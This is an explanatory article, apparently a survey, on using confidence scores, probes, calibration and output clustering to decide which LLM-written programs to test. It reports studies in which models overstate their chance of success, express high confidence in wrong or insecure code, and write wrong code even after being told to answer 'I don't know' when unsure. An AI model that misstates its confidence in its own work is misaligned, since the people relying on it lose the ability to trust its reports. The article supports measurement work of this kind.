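# Using confidence scores to decide when to test AI-generated code

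## What does it mean to test code only when the model seems unsure?

Large language models can write programs from descriptions in ordinary English, but a program may not do what its description asks. The usual way to check is to run the program on some inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Researchers call this kind of testing execution-based verification. Selective testing reduces this work by first giving each program a confidence score, which estimates how likely the program is to be right, and then testing only the programs with low scores. Many papers instead use an uncertainty score, where a high number means the program is probably wrong.

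Reading the code is a poor substitute for testing it, because wrong programs often look right. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Its function sorted the common elements, but the return statement then converted the sorted list to a set, which does not keep order. The function passed every test that came with the exercise. An extra test, with the list [6, 8, 1] as both inputs, exposed the mistake.

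Somebody has to write the tests, though, and a tool that suggests code as the programmer types may not have time to run them. Generated code can also damage the machine it runs on, which is why Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built a sealed-off environment for it. Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per HumanEval exercise from about 10 to 764. They found that running them all could take a lot of computation, so they also made a reduced set of about 16 per exercise that catches nearly as many errors.

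A confidence score can take almost no extra computation. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of code) as it writes, and software only has to average those numbers. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of score on Codex-S, an early OpenAI coding model. With one program per exercise, Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval exercises. When it wrote 100 programs per exercise and the researchers kept the one with the highest average log-probability, the figure rose to 44.5%. Using the tests to choose among the 100 programs raised the figure to 77.5%, so choosing by score gave about a sixth of the improvement that choosing by tests did.

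### The five parts of the pipeline

A selective-testing pipeline consists of a generator, a score, a threshold, a check and an action, in that order. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) built a small one in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, using three very small models as generators (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B). For the score, they trained a probe, a classifier that reads the generator's internal activations and outputs an uncertainty score. They set each model's threshold by trying values from 0.3 to 0.7 on held-out problems. When the uncertainty exceeded the threshold, one version of the system checked the program against tests and, if it failed, generated a new one, up to a limit of five attempts.

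The score and the threshold together form a gate, a rule that decides whether to run the next, more resource-intensive step. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, compare the main types of score. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but many leading commercial models do not consistently provide them. Sampling several answers and measuring how well they agree works with any model, but requires generating the extra answers. Asking the model to state its confidence takes little computation and is always possible, but has little theory behind it.

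The system must also choose what to do after the check. It can return a program that passes. If the program fails, the system can generate another, pass the task to a stronger and more expensive model, or abstain, which means returning no program because none seems reliable enough. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) would also have the system ask the developer a question when the task description is ambiguous. That seems right, since running tests cannot show what the developer meant.

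### Who decides that a program is right

Trusted tests are tests whose expected outputs people accept as correct, such as a project's own suite or a benchmark's hidden tests. A model can also generate tests, but their expected outputs may be wrong, so a failure may come from a bad test rather than a bad program. A pipeline in real use may have only generated tests. Researchers still grade its output with trusted tests, and if they also let the pipeline use those tests while it runs, they are measuring a best case.

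The usual grade is Pass@1, the share of tasks whose single submitted program passes the trusted tests. It belongs to a family, pass@k, which measures the chance that at least one of k programs passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs for a task, counting the c that pass, and computing

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. With k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, so a task on which 50 of 200 programs pass contributes 0.25 to the average.

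Pass@1 measures how often programs are correct, but it doesn't measure whether the wrong ones had lower confidence scores. Researchers use two other measures for that. AUROC (AUC in some papers) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the programs are correct. For example, about 80% of the programs scored 0.8 should be correct.

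A gate that tests only low-scoring programs depends on how the scores rank the programs. Halving both the scores and the threshold would send the same programs to the tests. Good calibration does not make up for poor ranking. If 80% of programs are right and every one scores 0.8, calibration is perfect, but the scores give no basis for choosing which programs to test. Calibration does matter for deciding whether a test run is worthwhile, because that calculation multiplies the chance of an error by the loss it would cause, so the chance has to be a real probability.

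Results for CodeLlama-7B-Instruct show that confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating correct programs from incorrect ones. On MBPP+, a set of introductory Python tasks, Rathnasuriya and Yang found an average token confidence of 0.925 for programs that passed and 0.919 for programs that failed. Only 46% passed, but anyone who read those scores as probabilities would have skipped nearly every test. Recalibrating them cut the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.459 to 0.248. But predicting 46% for every program would also give 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248, so the recalibrated scores were on the right scale but still gave a gate no way to tell good programs from bad.

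### One hundred programs

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are wrong. The gate flags 30 for testing, including 15 of the wrong ones. The tests catch 80% of the wrong programs they run on and never reject a correct one.

Of the 15 wrong programs that are tested, 12 fail and 3 pass. Another 5 wrong programs, called confident errors, are never tested because their confidence scores were high. Selective testing therefore catches 12 errors and misses 8 in 30 test runs. Testing every program would catch 16 errors in 100 runs.

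| Policy | Test runs | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Test 30 programs at random (average) | 30 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Test the 30 that the gate flags | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| Test everything | 100 | 16 | 4 |

The gate's 30 test runs catch 12 errors, or one for every 2.5 runs. The other 70 runs would catch 4 more errors, or one for every 17.5 runs. Whether those extra runs are worth doing depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

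Test results also change the estimated chance that a program is wrong. Before testing, that chance is 50% for a flagged program. Of the 18 flagged programs that pass their tests, 3 are wrong, so a pass lowers the chance to about 17%. Of the 70 untested programs, 5 are wrong, or about 7%. A flagged program that has passed is therefore still more than twice as likely to be wrong as an untested one, and a pipeline that treats every pass as proof of correctness ignores this difference.

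The gate in this example is a good one, with an AUROC of about 0.87 if the scores of right and wrong programs each follow a bell curve of the same width. Rathnasuriya and Yang computed 17 scores for programs generated by four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder), and the best score for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC of only 0.598 to 0.696. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a gate with an AUROC of 0.70 would include about 10 of the wrong programs among the 30 it flags, and the tests would catch about 8 of them.

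### The general rule, and when it misleads

The share of errors caught equals the gate's recall (the share of wrong programs it flags) times the tests' detection rate (the share of wrong programs they catch when run). Here the gate flags 15 of 20 wrong programs, or 75%, and the tests detect 80% of the wrong programs they run on, so together they catch 12 of the 20, or 60%. The share caught can't exceed either factor. With this gate, even perfect tests would catch only 75% of the errors, and if the gate flagged every wrong program, these tests would still catch only 80%.

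The rule is exact only if the detection rate is measured on the programs the gate flags. People will more often know the rate for wrong programs in general, which can differ because tests may miss the same errors that the score misses. Suppose the tests still catch 12 of the 15 flagged errors but would catch only 1 of the 5 confident ones. The overall detection rate is then 13 in 20, or 65%, so the rule predicts that 49% of errors will be caught, although the gate still catches 60%. The fallback of testing everything becomes less useful, since it now catches 13 errors instead of 16, only one more than the gate catches, and takes 70 extra runs.

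There is some reason to expect this kind of overlap. Rathnasuriya and Yang show two programs that CodeLlama wrote for the same task. One compares every pair of elements in a list, while the other wrongly compares only neighbours. The average token confidence is about the same for both. A test would also fail to distinguish them if the relevant pair were next to each other in the list.

An error that the trusted tests also miss distorts the measurements more, because the experimenter counts the program as correct. If the 100 programs contained 5 such errors on top of the known 20, the pipeline would have caught 12 of 25, or 48%, but the published figure would still be 60%. The effect was large in 2023, when Liu and colleagues ran 26 models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, on their enlarged HumanEval suite and pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k.

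### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks supply most of the trusted tests in this field:

- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average; HumanEval+ is the version with the enlarged suite.
- MBPP, from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each by the count in *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024); MBPP+ keeps 378 tasks and tests them harder.
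- BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that call on 139 software libraries, which brings it closer to everyday programming.
- LiveCodeBench, which *LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced, keeps adding new problems so that models are less likely to have met them in training.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects, and mostly serves to test coding agents, models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they submit a change.

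In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, said that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured the abilities of leading models. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce the original fix or task text from memory for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI,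 now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

Researchers can still use results on SWE-bench Verified to compare methods of selective testing, provided that the methods use the same model on the same tasks, but not to measure what current models can do. The benchmark's faults probably distort measurements of confidence scores too. When an over-strict test rejects a correct program that the model was confident about, the confidence score looks worse than it is. When a model has memorised a fix, it is likely to be both confident and correct, which makes the score look better.

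Even sound tests check only part of what a project wants from a change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by GPT-5 and by Claude models from 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. After adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but did not meet the project's standards for style and quality, which neither a correctness score nor a test run would normally detect.

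## How well can a score pick out wrong code before anything is run?

Scores that need no test run usually do better than chance at telling right programs from wrong ones, but not by much. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) compared several such scores on three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B. The models wrote whole functions, filled in missing lines in open-source Python projects and fixed one-line bugs. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the project's tests.

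The researchers graded each score by its skill, meaning how far it improves on giving every program the average pass rate. If the pass rate is p, that constant prediction has a Brier score of p(1 − p), and

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (p(1 − p)).

A skill of 0 means a confidence score does no better than the constant prediction, and a skill of 1 means it predicts perfectly. Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. Before any adjustment, the best confidence score in the study had a skill of about 0.05, and most had a skill below 0.

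### Scores from token probabilities

The cheapest scores use probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. For a program of T tokens, the length-normalised log-probability is

L = (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ),

where p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t. Without the division by T, long programs would look uncertain just because they are long. Mean token entropy also takes account of the tokens the model did not write. At each position the entropy is

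Hₜ = − Σ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary, and the score is the average over all positions. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single rival has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69; if 50 rivals share it equally, the entropy is 2.65. The log-probability is the same in both cases.

In practice, the extra information in mean entropy seems to matter little. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, Rathnasuriya and Yang found AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.64 for mean entropy and 0.52 to 0.67 for perplexity, which ranks programs the same way L does.

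Both scores work poorly on code. One wrong operator can break a program, whereas a reader can usually follow a sentence with one wrong word. Averaging the token probabilities hides a low probability on that operator. In a program of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, lowering one token to 0.30 only reduces the average from 0.990 to 0.983.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the text of a program is, which is an imperfect guide to whether the program will pass its tests. The same program can be written in many ways. A model may put most of its probability on one algorithm but split it between a loop and a list comprehension, or between two variable names. This raises its entropy, although either choice would pass the tests. Entropy can also be low on a wrong line, if the line resembles a lot of code in the training data.

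*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) proposes fixing the averaging problem by averaging only the five highest token entropies in the program. The paper tests this on HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of competition problems from the APPS benchmark. Switching from mean entropy to this method raised the average AUROC from 0.657 to 0.728 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.547 to 0.673 for Devstral Small and from 0.483 to 0.588 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. For Qwen3-14B, it matched the best method that compares several sampled programs, and took 2.3 seconds per problem instead of 7.1. But it isn't dependable, since its AUROC for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on HumanEval was 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

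With Qwen3-14B, the five highest entropies among code tokens predicted wrong programs with an AUROC of 0.716. The five highest among comment tokens gave 0.375, which means programs with more uncertain comments were more likely to be correct. Even so, using all tokens worked slightly better than using code tokens alone.

The paper's method combines three scores: the token entropy, the agreement among ten plans that the model writes in ordinary English, and the share of generated tests that the program passes. Its average AUROC across five models was 0.776, against 0.696 for the best method designed for prose. However, the test score requires running the code, and it seems to contribute the most. On MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the combination had an AUROC of 0.748, which fell to 0.617 without the generated tests and only to 0.746 without the entropy.

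### Asking the model about its own code

Another approach is to show the finished program to the model and ask whether it is right. The model can state its confidence as a number, which takes one short extra call. A related score, P(True), asks for a true-or-false answer and uses the probability the model gives to "True". Because a model may also put some probability on other wordings, Spiess and colleagues tried a normalised version:

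P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

This needs access to token probabilities and one more pass over the task and the program, but only one token of output.

Different scores work best for different models. After the researchers rescaled every score to fit known results, GPT-3.5's normalised P(True) had a skill of 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.11 on MBPP, while its stated confidence had almost none. For Codex, normalised P(True) reached only 0.03 and 0.00, but average token probability reached 0.14 and 0.12. Adding similar cases, found by text search, to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's skill at judging its line completions from 0 to 0.15.

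In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of success before attempting BigCodeBench tasks. Within the Claude family, each successive model was less overconfident than the one before. Every model tested remained somewhat overconfident, even when given a record of its past successes and failures.

Giving a model the option to decline does not reliably stop it from writing wrong code either. Rathnasuriya and Yang told their models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". For one task, which was to write a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, OpenCoder wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares. The researchers describe the same behaviour in the other models but do not say how often it occurred.

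### Probes on hidden states

Probes read a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. To train one, researchers run many programs against trusted tests, record a hidden state h for each program, and fit a logistic regression:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where the weights w and the constant b come from the training data. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), h comes from the last token of a prompt that asks the model to judge the program, just before the model gives its verdict. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also describes probes that read the hidden states of all the code tokens in order. A trained probe adds almost no computation, but training one takes a model with open weights and a supply of programs that someone has already tested.

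Probes can predict whether code will be correct before the model has written any of it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained one on the last token of the prompt, using Qwen3-4B and 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. On held-out tasks, it predicted whether the first attempt would be right with an AUROC of 0.881. The AUROC was still 0.842 after correcting for prompt length, which gave 0.657 on its own. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried six pre-generation uncertainty scores, of which the best reached 0.70 and most were close to guessing.

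The probe is presumably detecting hard tasks. That could help a gate decide which tasks to run tests for, but the probe gives the same score to every program the model might write for a task, so it cannot be used to choose between them. The result also comes from one small model on one benchmark, and probes often do worse on tasks unlike their training data.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how much worse a score works on a different benchmark from the one it was fitted on. They took the difference between a model's average hidden states for right and wrong programs as a "correctness direction", and used it to pick the right program out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. With their best settings for BigCodeBench, directions fitted on some of its tasks picked the right program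 for 71–77% of the others, depending on the model. For Mistral, CodeLlama and OpenCoder, directions fitted on MBPP+ picked the right program for only 36–41% of BigCodeBench tasks. Different settings were best on HumanEval.

Such probes may partly learn style. Each training pair contains a benchmark's reference solution and a model's failed attempt, which differ in much more than the bug. The researchers therefore made new pairs that differ only in a small inserted bug. On BigCodeBench, the directions learned from these pairs separated them with high accuracy, but were not similarly accurate at choosing among ordinary candidates.

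A probe may not beat simpler scores even on familiar tasks. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested probes on six diffusion models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. The probes distinguished passing programs from failing ones, but they did not consistently do better than the models' own confidence.

### Finding the wrong line

A score for each line could show a developer where to look. Gros and Devanbu (2025) tested such scores in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, which required knowing which lines were wrong. They took failing programs by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and had two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, look for the smallest repair that passed the tests. They counted any line that the repair changed as wrong, even if the only fault was a single ">=", as in one GPT-4o program.

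| Score for each line | AUROC, GPT-4o's code | AUROC, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Probes can also be used on code from closed models. GPT-4o's hidden states are not public, so the probes for its code used the hidden states of a small Qwen model that had been given the same text.

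The probes in the table were trained and tested on different programs from the same mix of four benchmarks. When Gros and Devanbu held out a whole benchmark, the AUROC for GPT-4o's code fell to between 0.55 and 0.67. The AUROC in the table may be higher partly because the probes could detect which benchmark a program came from, since GPT-4o failed 15% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 76% of those from RepoCod, which uses functions from popular GitHub projects. On RepoCod, the most realistic of the four, probes trained on the other three never had a skill above 0.08 for either model's code.

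### Confident errors

A gate does not test the programs ranked near the top, so wrong programs there matter most. Rathnasuriya and Yang studied this with their four models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.598 to 0.696, which means a random failing program outranks a random passing one 30–40% of the time. Getting these results requires choosing the best score for each model and benchmark, and that score varied. One score based on several samples had an AUROC of 0.696 for DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+ but 0.565 for Qwen2.5-Coder on the same tasks.

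On HumanEval+, the average token confidence of passing programs was at most 0.012 higher than that of failing ones. On BigCodeBench, failing programs averaged higher than passing ones for two models, CodeLlama (0.956 versus 0.943) and Qwen2.5-Coder (0.920 versus 0.897). CodeLlama's gap was larger when only the least confident tenth of the tokens was counted, with 0.730 for failing programs and 0.602 for passing ones.

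The researchers do not explain the reversal. Perhaps some of the failing programs consist of text that is easy to predict, such as code copied from the prompt. Similarly, Spiess and colleagues noticed that CodeGen2 often repeated a buggy line it was given to fix.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also measured accuracy when a system accepts only the programs with the highest confidence scores. On MBPP+, this raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 46% overall to 66% among the top tenth, and Qwen2.5-Coder's from 66% overall to 80% among the top quarter. It did not help OpenCoder, whose accuracy was 71% overall, 67% in the top quarter and 71% in the top tenth. On BigCodeBench, no program in the top tenth passed for either CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder.

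It is hard to predict which models will have this problem. Accuracy is a poor guide, since OpenCoder was the most accurate of the four on MBPP+ and gained nothing from filtering. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made both models tested more confident in their failing programs. OpenCoder's average confidence in those programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, with no clear change in AUROC. DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC improved from 0.439 to 0.565, so a model can become more confident in its wrong code even as its scores rank that code below correct code more often.

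The one hopeful sign was that, on HumanEval+, the hidden states for failing programs by CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder varied in more directions than those for passing programs across many of the middle and later layers. The researchers call this finding exploratory and did not turn it into a score.

Some tasks are too hard for a model. In 50 attempts at each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks, CodeLlama wrote no passing program for about 90 tasks, and OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote none for 45 to 50. Any program for those tasks that has a high confidence score is wrong despite the score.

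### Security flaws

A confidence score that could flag insecure code would be especially valuable, because such code can pass ordinary tests. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) examined 36,000 programs that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. Depending on the model and settings, between 5% and 17% of the programs were secure, meaning that they passed their functional tests and withstood a set of attacks.

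Token probabilities were almost useless as a warning. About 85% of GPT-4o-mini's programs and 83% of Gemini's had a confidence of at least 0.8 but were graded insecure. With stated confidence, the share was 9% to 38%, depending on the model and on which of the paper's two sets of figures is used. Some of this overconfidence may come from the experiment itself. The models were prompted to estimate how likely the code was to be secure assuming that it worked, but the grading counted code that didn't work as insecure.

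Asking GPT-4o-mini to list possible vulnerabilities before stating its confidence made it less confident in general but no better at spotting the secure programs. At the highest temperature, the setting that makes output most varied, its stated confidence was on average only 3 percentage points too high. But its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.12. Only 12.2% of its programs were secure, so predicting 12.2% for every program would have scored 0.11.

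The researchers then gave the models 125 known vulnerabilities to patch in real projects, written in C, Java, PHP and Python. Of all the patches, 70–83% both failed and had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. These tasks differ from the single-file programs in more than size, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that results on short exercises are too optimistic.

### What recalibration can and cannot fix

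The usual fix for scores that are consistently too high is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the score to the observed chance of passing. Success is usually measured by expected calibration error. Programs are grouped by score, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean score and the share of its programs that passed, with larger groups given more weight. In experiments by Spiess and colleagues, Platt scaling cut this error from 0.32 to 0.03 on average.

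After rescaling, even a score with no relation to correctness can reach a calibration error near zero, because the fitted curve assigns every program the average pass rate. Its skill score would still be near zero. The best skill after rescaling was 0.15, and many scores stayed at zero. In the study of overconfident failure, no recalibrated score had a skill above 0.041.

Rescaling a score with a strictly increasing curve doesn't help a gate find more errors, because the ranking stays the same. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports this effect in models that classify code as defective or vulnerable. Recalibrating one model's entropy score cut its calibration error from 12.9% to about 2.2%, but the paper's measure of how well the score chose which predictions to accept stayed near 0.754.

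If a pipeline needs real probabilities, rescaling the scores requires tested examples from a similar task. Spiess and colleagues found that it could take more than 64 such examples before rescaling gave a positive skill. A rescaling curve fitted on HumanEval or MBPP worked nearly as well on the other, with average skill falling only from 0.14 to 0.12. When a curve fitted on line completions was applied to whole functions, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than not using a score at all.

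Changes to existing code may need finer-grained scoring, because a small edit often decides whether the result is right. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that, across 14 models, fine-grained scores had lower calibration error than scores for the whole output. Using local rescaling curves instead of a single one reduced the error further. Local curves can also change how programs rank, so they might improve a gate's choices, but lower calibration error alone does not show that they do.

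### The floor under a gate's misses

A gate can catch more confident errors by lowering its uncertainty threshold, but it then has to test many more programs. Return to the 100 programs of which 20 are wrong, and suppose again that the scores of right and wrong programs follow bell curves of the same width. If the gate flags a share r of the wrong programs, it also flags a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) − d)

of the right ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, which fixes the AUROC at Φ(d/√2). This gives the number of programs that the gate must send for testing:

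| Wrong programs flagged | Tests needed, AUROC 0.60 | Tests needed, AUROC 0.70 | Tests needed, AUROC 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 39 | 28 | 15 |
| 15 of 20 | 65 | 53 | 30 |
| 18 of 20 | 84 | 74 | 49 |
| 19 of 20 | 91 | 84 | 62 |

An AUROC of 0.70 is slightly above the best that Rathnasuriya and Yang found for scores computed on finished programs. At that level, finding half the errors in a set of 100 programs takes 28 tests, and finding all but one takes 84. Finding the last one could mean testing the remaining 16 programs.

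In results on real programs, the programs scored as most certain still included wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote 129 wrong programs for the 378 MBPP+ tasks, and entropy ranked its programs more accurately than those of most of the other models. Testing all but the most certain quarter would take 283 runs and leave 20 wrong programs untested. Testing all but the most certain tenth would take 340 runs and leave 8. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, all 285 programs in the most confident quarter were wrong. Leaving a random quarter untested would have missed fewer wrong programs, about 266.

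## What can be learned by running code without trusted tests?

Running code can produce a confidence score even when nobody knows the correct outputs. The usual method is to have a model write several programs for the same task, run them on the same inputs, and compare their outputs. If two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one is normally wrong. Programs that all agree are more likely to be right, but they may share a mistake.

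### Grouping programs by their outputs

Ravuri (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, describes the procedure in five steps:

1. Ask the model for n programs for the same task, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Ask a model for m inputs, but not for the outputs they should produce.
3. Run every program on every input in a sealed-off environment and record the outputs.
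4. Put two programs in the same group if their outputs match on all m inputs.
5. Take the largest group's share of the n programs as the confidence score. If it reaches a threshold, return a program from that group. Otherwise abstain.

Correct programs behave the same way even when their code looks different, whereas unrelated mistakes tend to produce different outputs. A large group of programs with matching outputs is therefore evidence that they are correct. Step 2 produces only inputs, so the method also avoids the wrong expected outputs that generated tests can contain.

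Suppose ten programs fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The largest group's share is 0.6. Another common score is semantic entropy, the entropy of the group shares:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

It would be 0 if all ten programs agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A third score is the chance that two programs drawn at random from the ten, with the same one allowed twice, behave differently:

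1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54.

These scores can rank tasks differently. Groups of 6 and 4 also have a largest share of 0.6, but their entropy is only 0.67 and their chance of disagreement is only 0.48.

Two programs that behave differently can end up in the same group if none of the inputs tried reveals the difference. If they differ on a share δ of all possible inputs, the chance that m random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − δ)^m. For a difference that affects 5% of inputs, that chance is 60% with 10 inputs and 0.6% with 100.

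### What disagreement proves

Disagreement sets a minimum on how often the model is wrong. Assume that each input has only one right output, and let E be the chance that a randomly drawn program is wrong. Two programs that behave differently can't both be right. The chance I that two random programs differ is therefore at most the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong:

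I ≤ E + E = 2E, so E ≥ I/2.

In the example, I is 0.54, so at least 27% of the programs are wrong.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) prove the same inequality in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, where they call I the incoherence. In their main theorem, I is the chance that two programs return different outputs for a single random input, and E is the chance that one program's output for that input is wrong. They also give a corresponding bound for a program's whole behaviour, which the example uses.

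The groups in the example give a stronger bound. Only one behaviour can be right, so at most six of the ten programs are right and at least 40% are wrong. This bound, one minus the largest group's share, is never lower than I/2. Both figures describe these ten programs, and another ten from the same model might split differently.

The bound doesn't show which programs are wrong. The group of six may well be right, and a gate that reacts to any disagreement would then send a correct program for testing. Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false positives. This is true if a positive means that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, but not if it means that the returned program is wrong. If all ten programs agree, the bound is zero, but the error rate could still have any value.

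The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on HumanEval and 426 MBPP tasks, with ten programs and 1,000 inputs per task. Among the tasks where a model made any error, its programs disagreed with one another on 69% for MBPP and 66% for HumanEval. When no disagreement appeared, the average error rate was lower but not negligible, falling from 30% to 19% on MBPP and from 11% to 5% on HumanEval.

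### Deciding whether two programs behave alike

Running programs on sample inputs can miss rare differences between them. Sharma and David (2025) instead used symbolic execution in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*. This method treats the inputs as unknowns, works out the conditions under which a program follows each path, and searches for an input on which two programs behave differently. If the search found no such input within ten seconds, they counted the programs as equivalent.

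They sampled five programs per LiveCodeBench problem from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and CodeGen-6B-mono, both old models. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between entropy and the share of tests passed was −0.56 on easy problems, −0.52 on medium ones and −0.49 on hard ones. For CodeGen, which they tried only on easy problems, it was −0.24. A version that ignored token probabilities and weighted every program equally did about as well, with −0.51 for GPT-3.5 and −0.31 for CodeGen on easy problems. An entropy method designed for prose, in which a language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing, had a correlation of only −0.04 for GPT-3.5.

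Unlike ordinary entropy, their formula adds up −log p over the groups without weighting each term by p, so a rare group raises the score a lot. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 programs, it gives 4.02, while ordinary entropy gives 0.90. More than half of the 4.02 comes from the group with one program.

Running the programs seems to work better than symbolic execution. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, compared five ways of grouping programs on LiveCodeBench, and grouping by outputs correlated most strongly with correctness. Symbolic execution often ran out of time on complex programs, which were then counted as equivalent. It also explored inputs the task rules out, such as negative array lengths.

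### Counting how much programs differ

Entropy treats two programs that differ on one input in a thousand like two that differ on every input. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, classify existing scores by four design choices:

- how to decide that two programs behave alike;
- whether to use only the sizes of the groups or also compare the groups with each other;
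- which groups to compare;
- whether a difference counts in full or by degree.

They found no existing score that compared groups by degree, so they proposed two. Let pᵢ be group i's share of the programs and dᵢⱼ the share of inputs on which groups i and j differ, with some crashes counting for less. Semantic distance entropy is

SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over each pair of groups.

The other score, DSDE, compares every group only with the group c that contains the program to be returned:

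DSDE = Σ pᵢ d꜀ᵢ, summed over all groups other than c.

If the groups of 6, 3 and 1 differ on every input, SDE is 0.27. DSDE is 0.4 if the returned program comes from the group of six and 0.9 if it comes from the group of one. DSDE suits a gate better because a gate's decision is about one particular program.

He and colleagues describe two LiveCodeBench tasks. For each task, ten programs split into groups of 8 and 2, so the entropy is the same. On the first task, the groups differed on only a tenth of the inputs, because two programs crashed on negative numbers, and the returned program was right. On the second, the groups differed on every input, and all ten programs were wrong.

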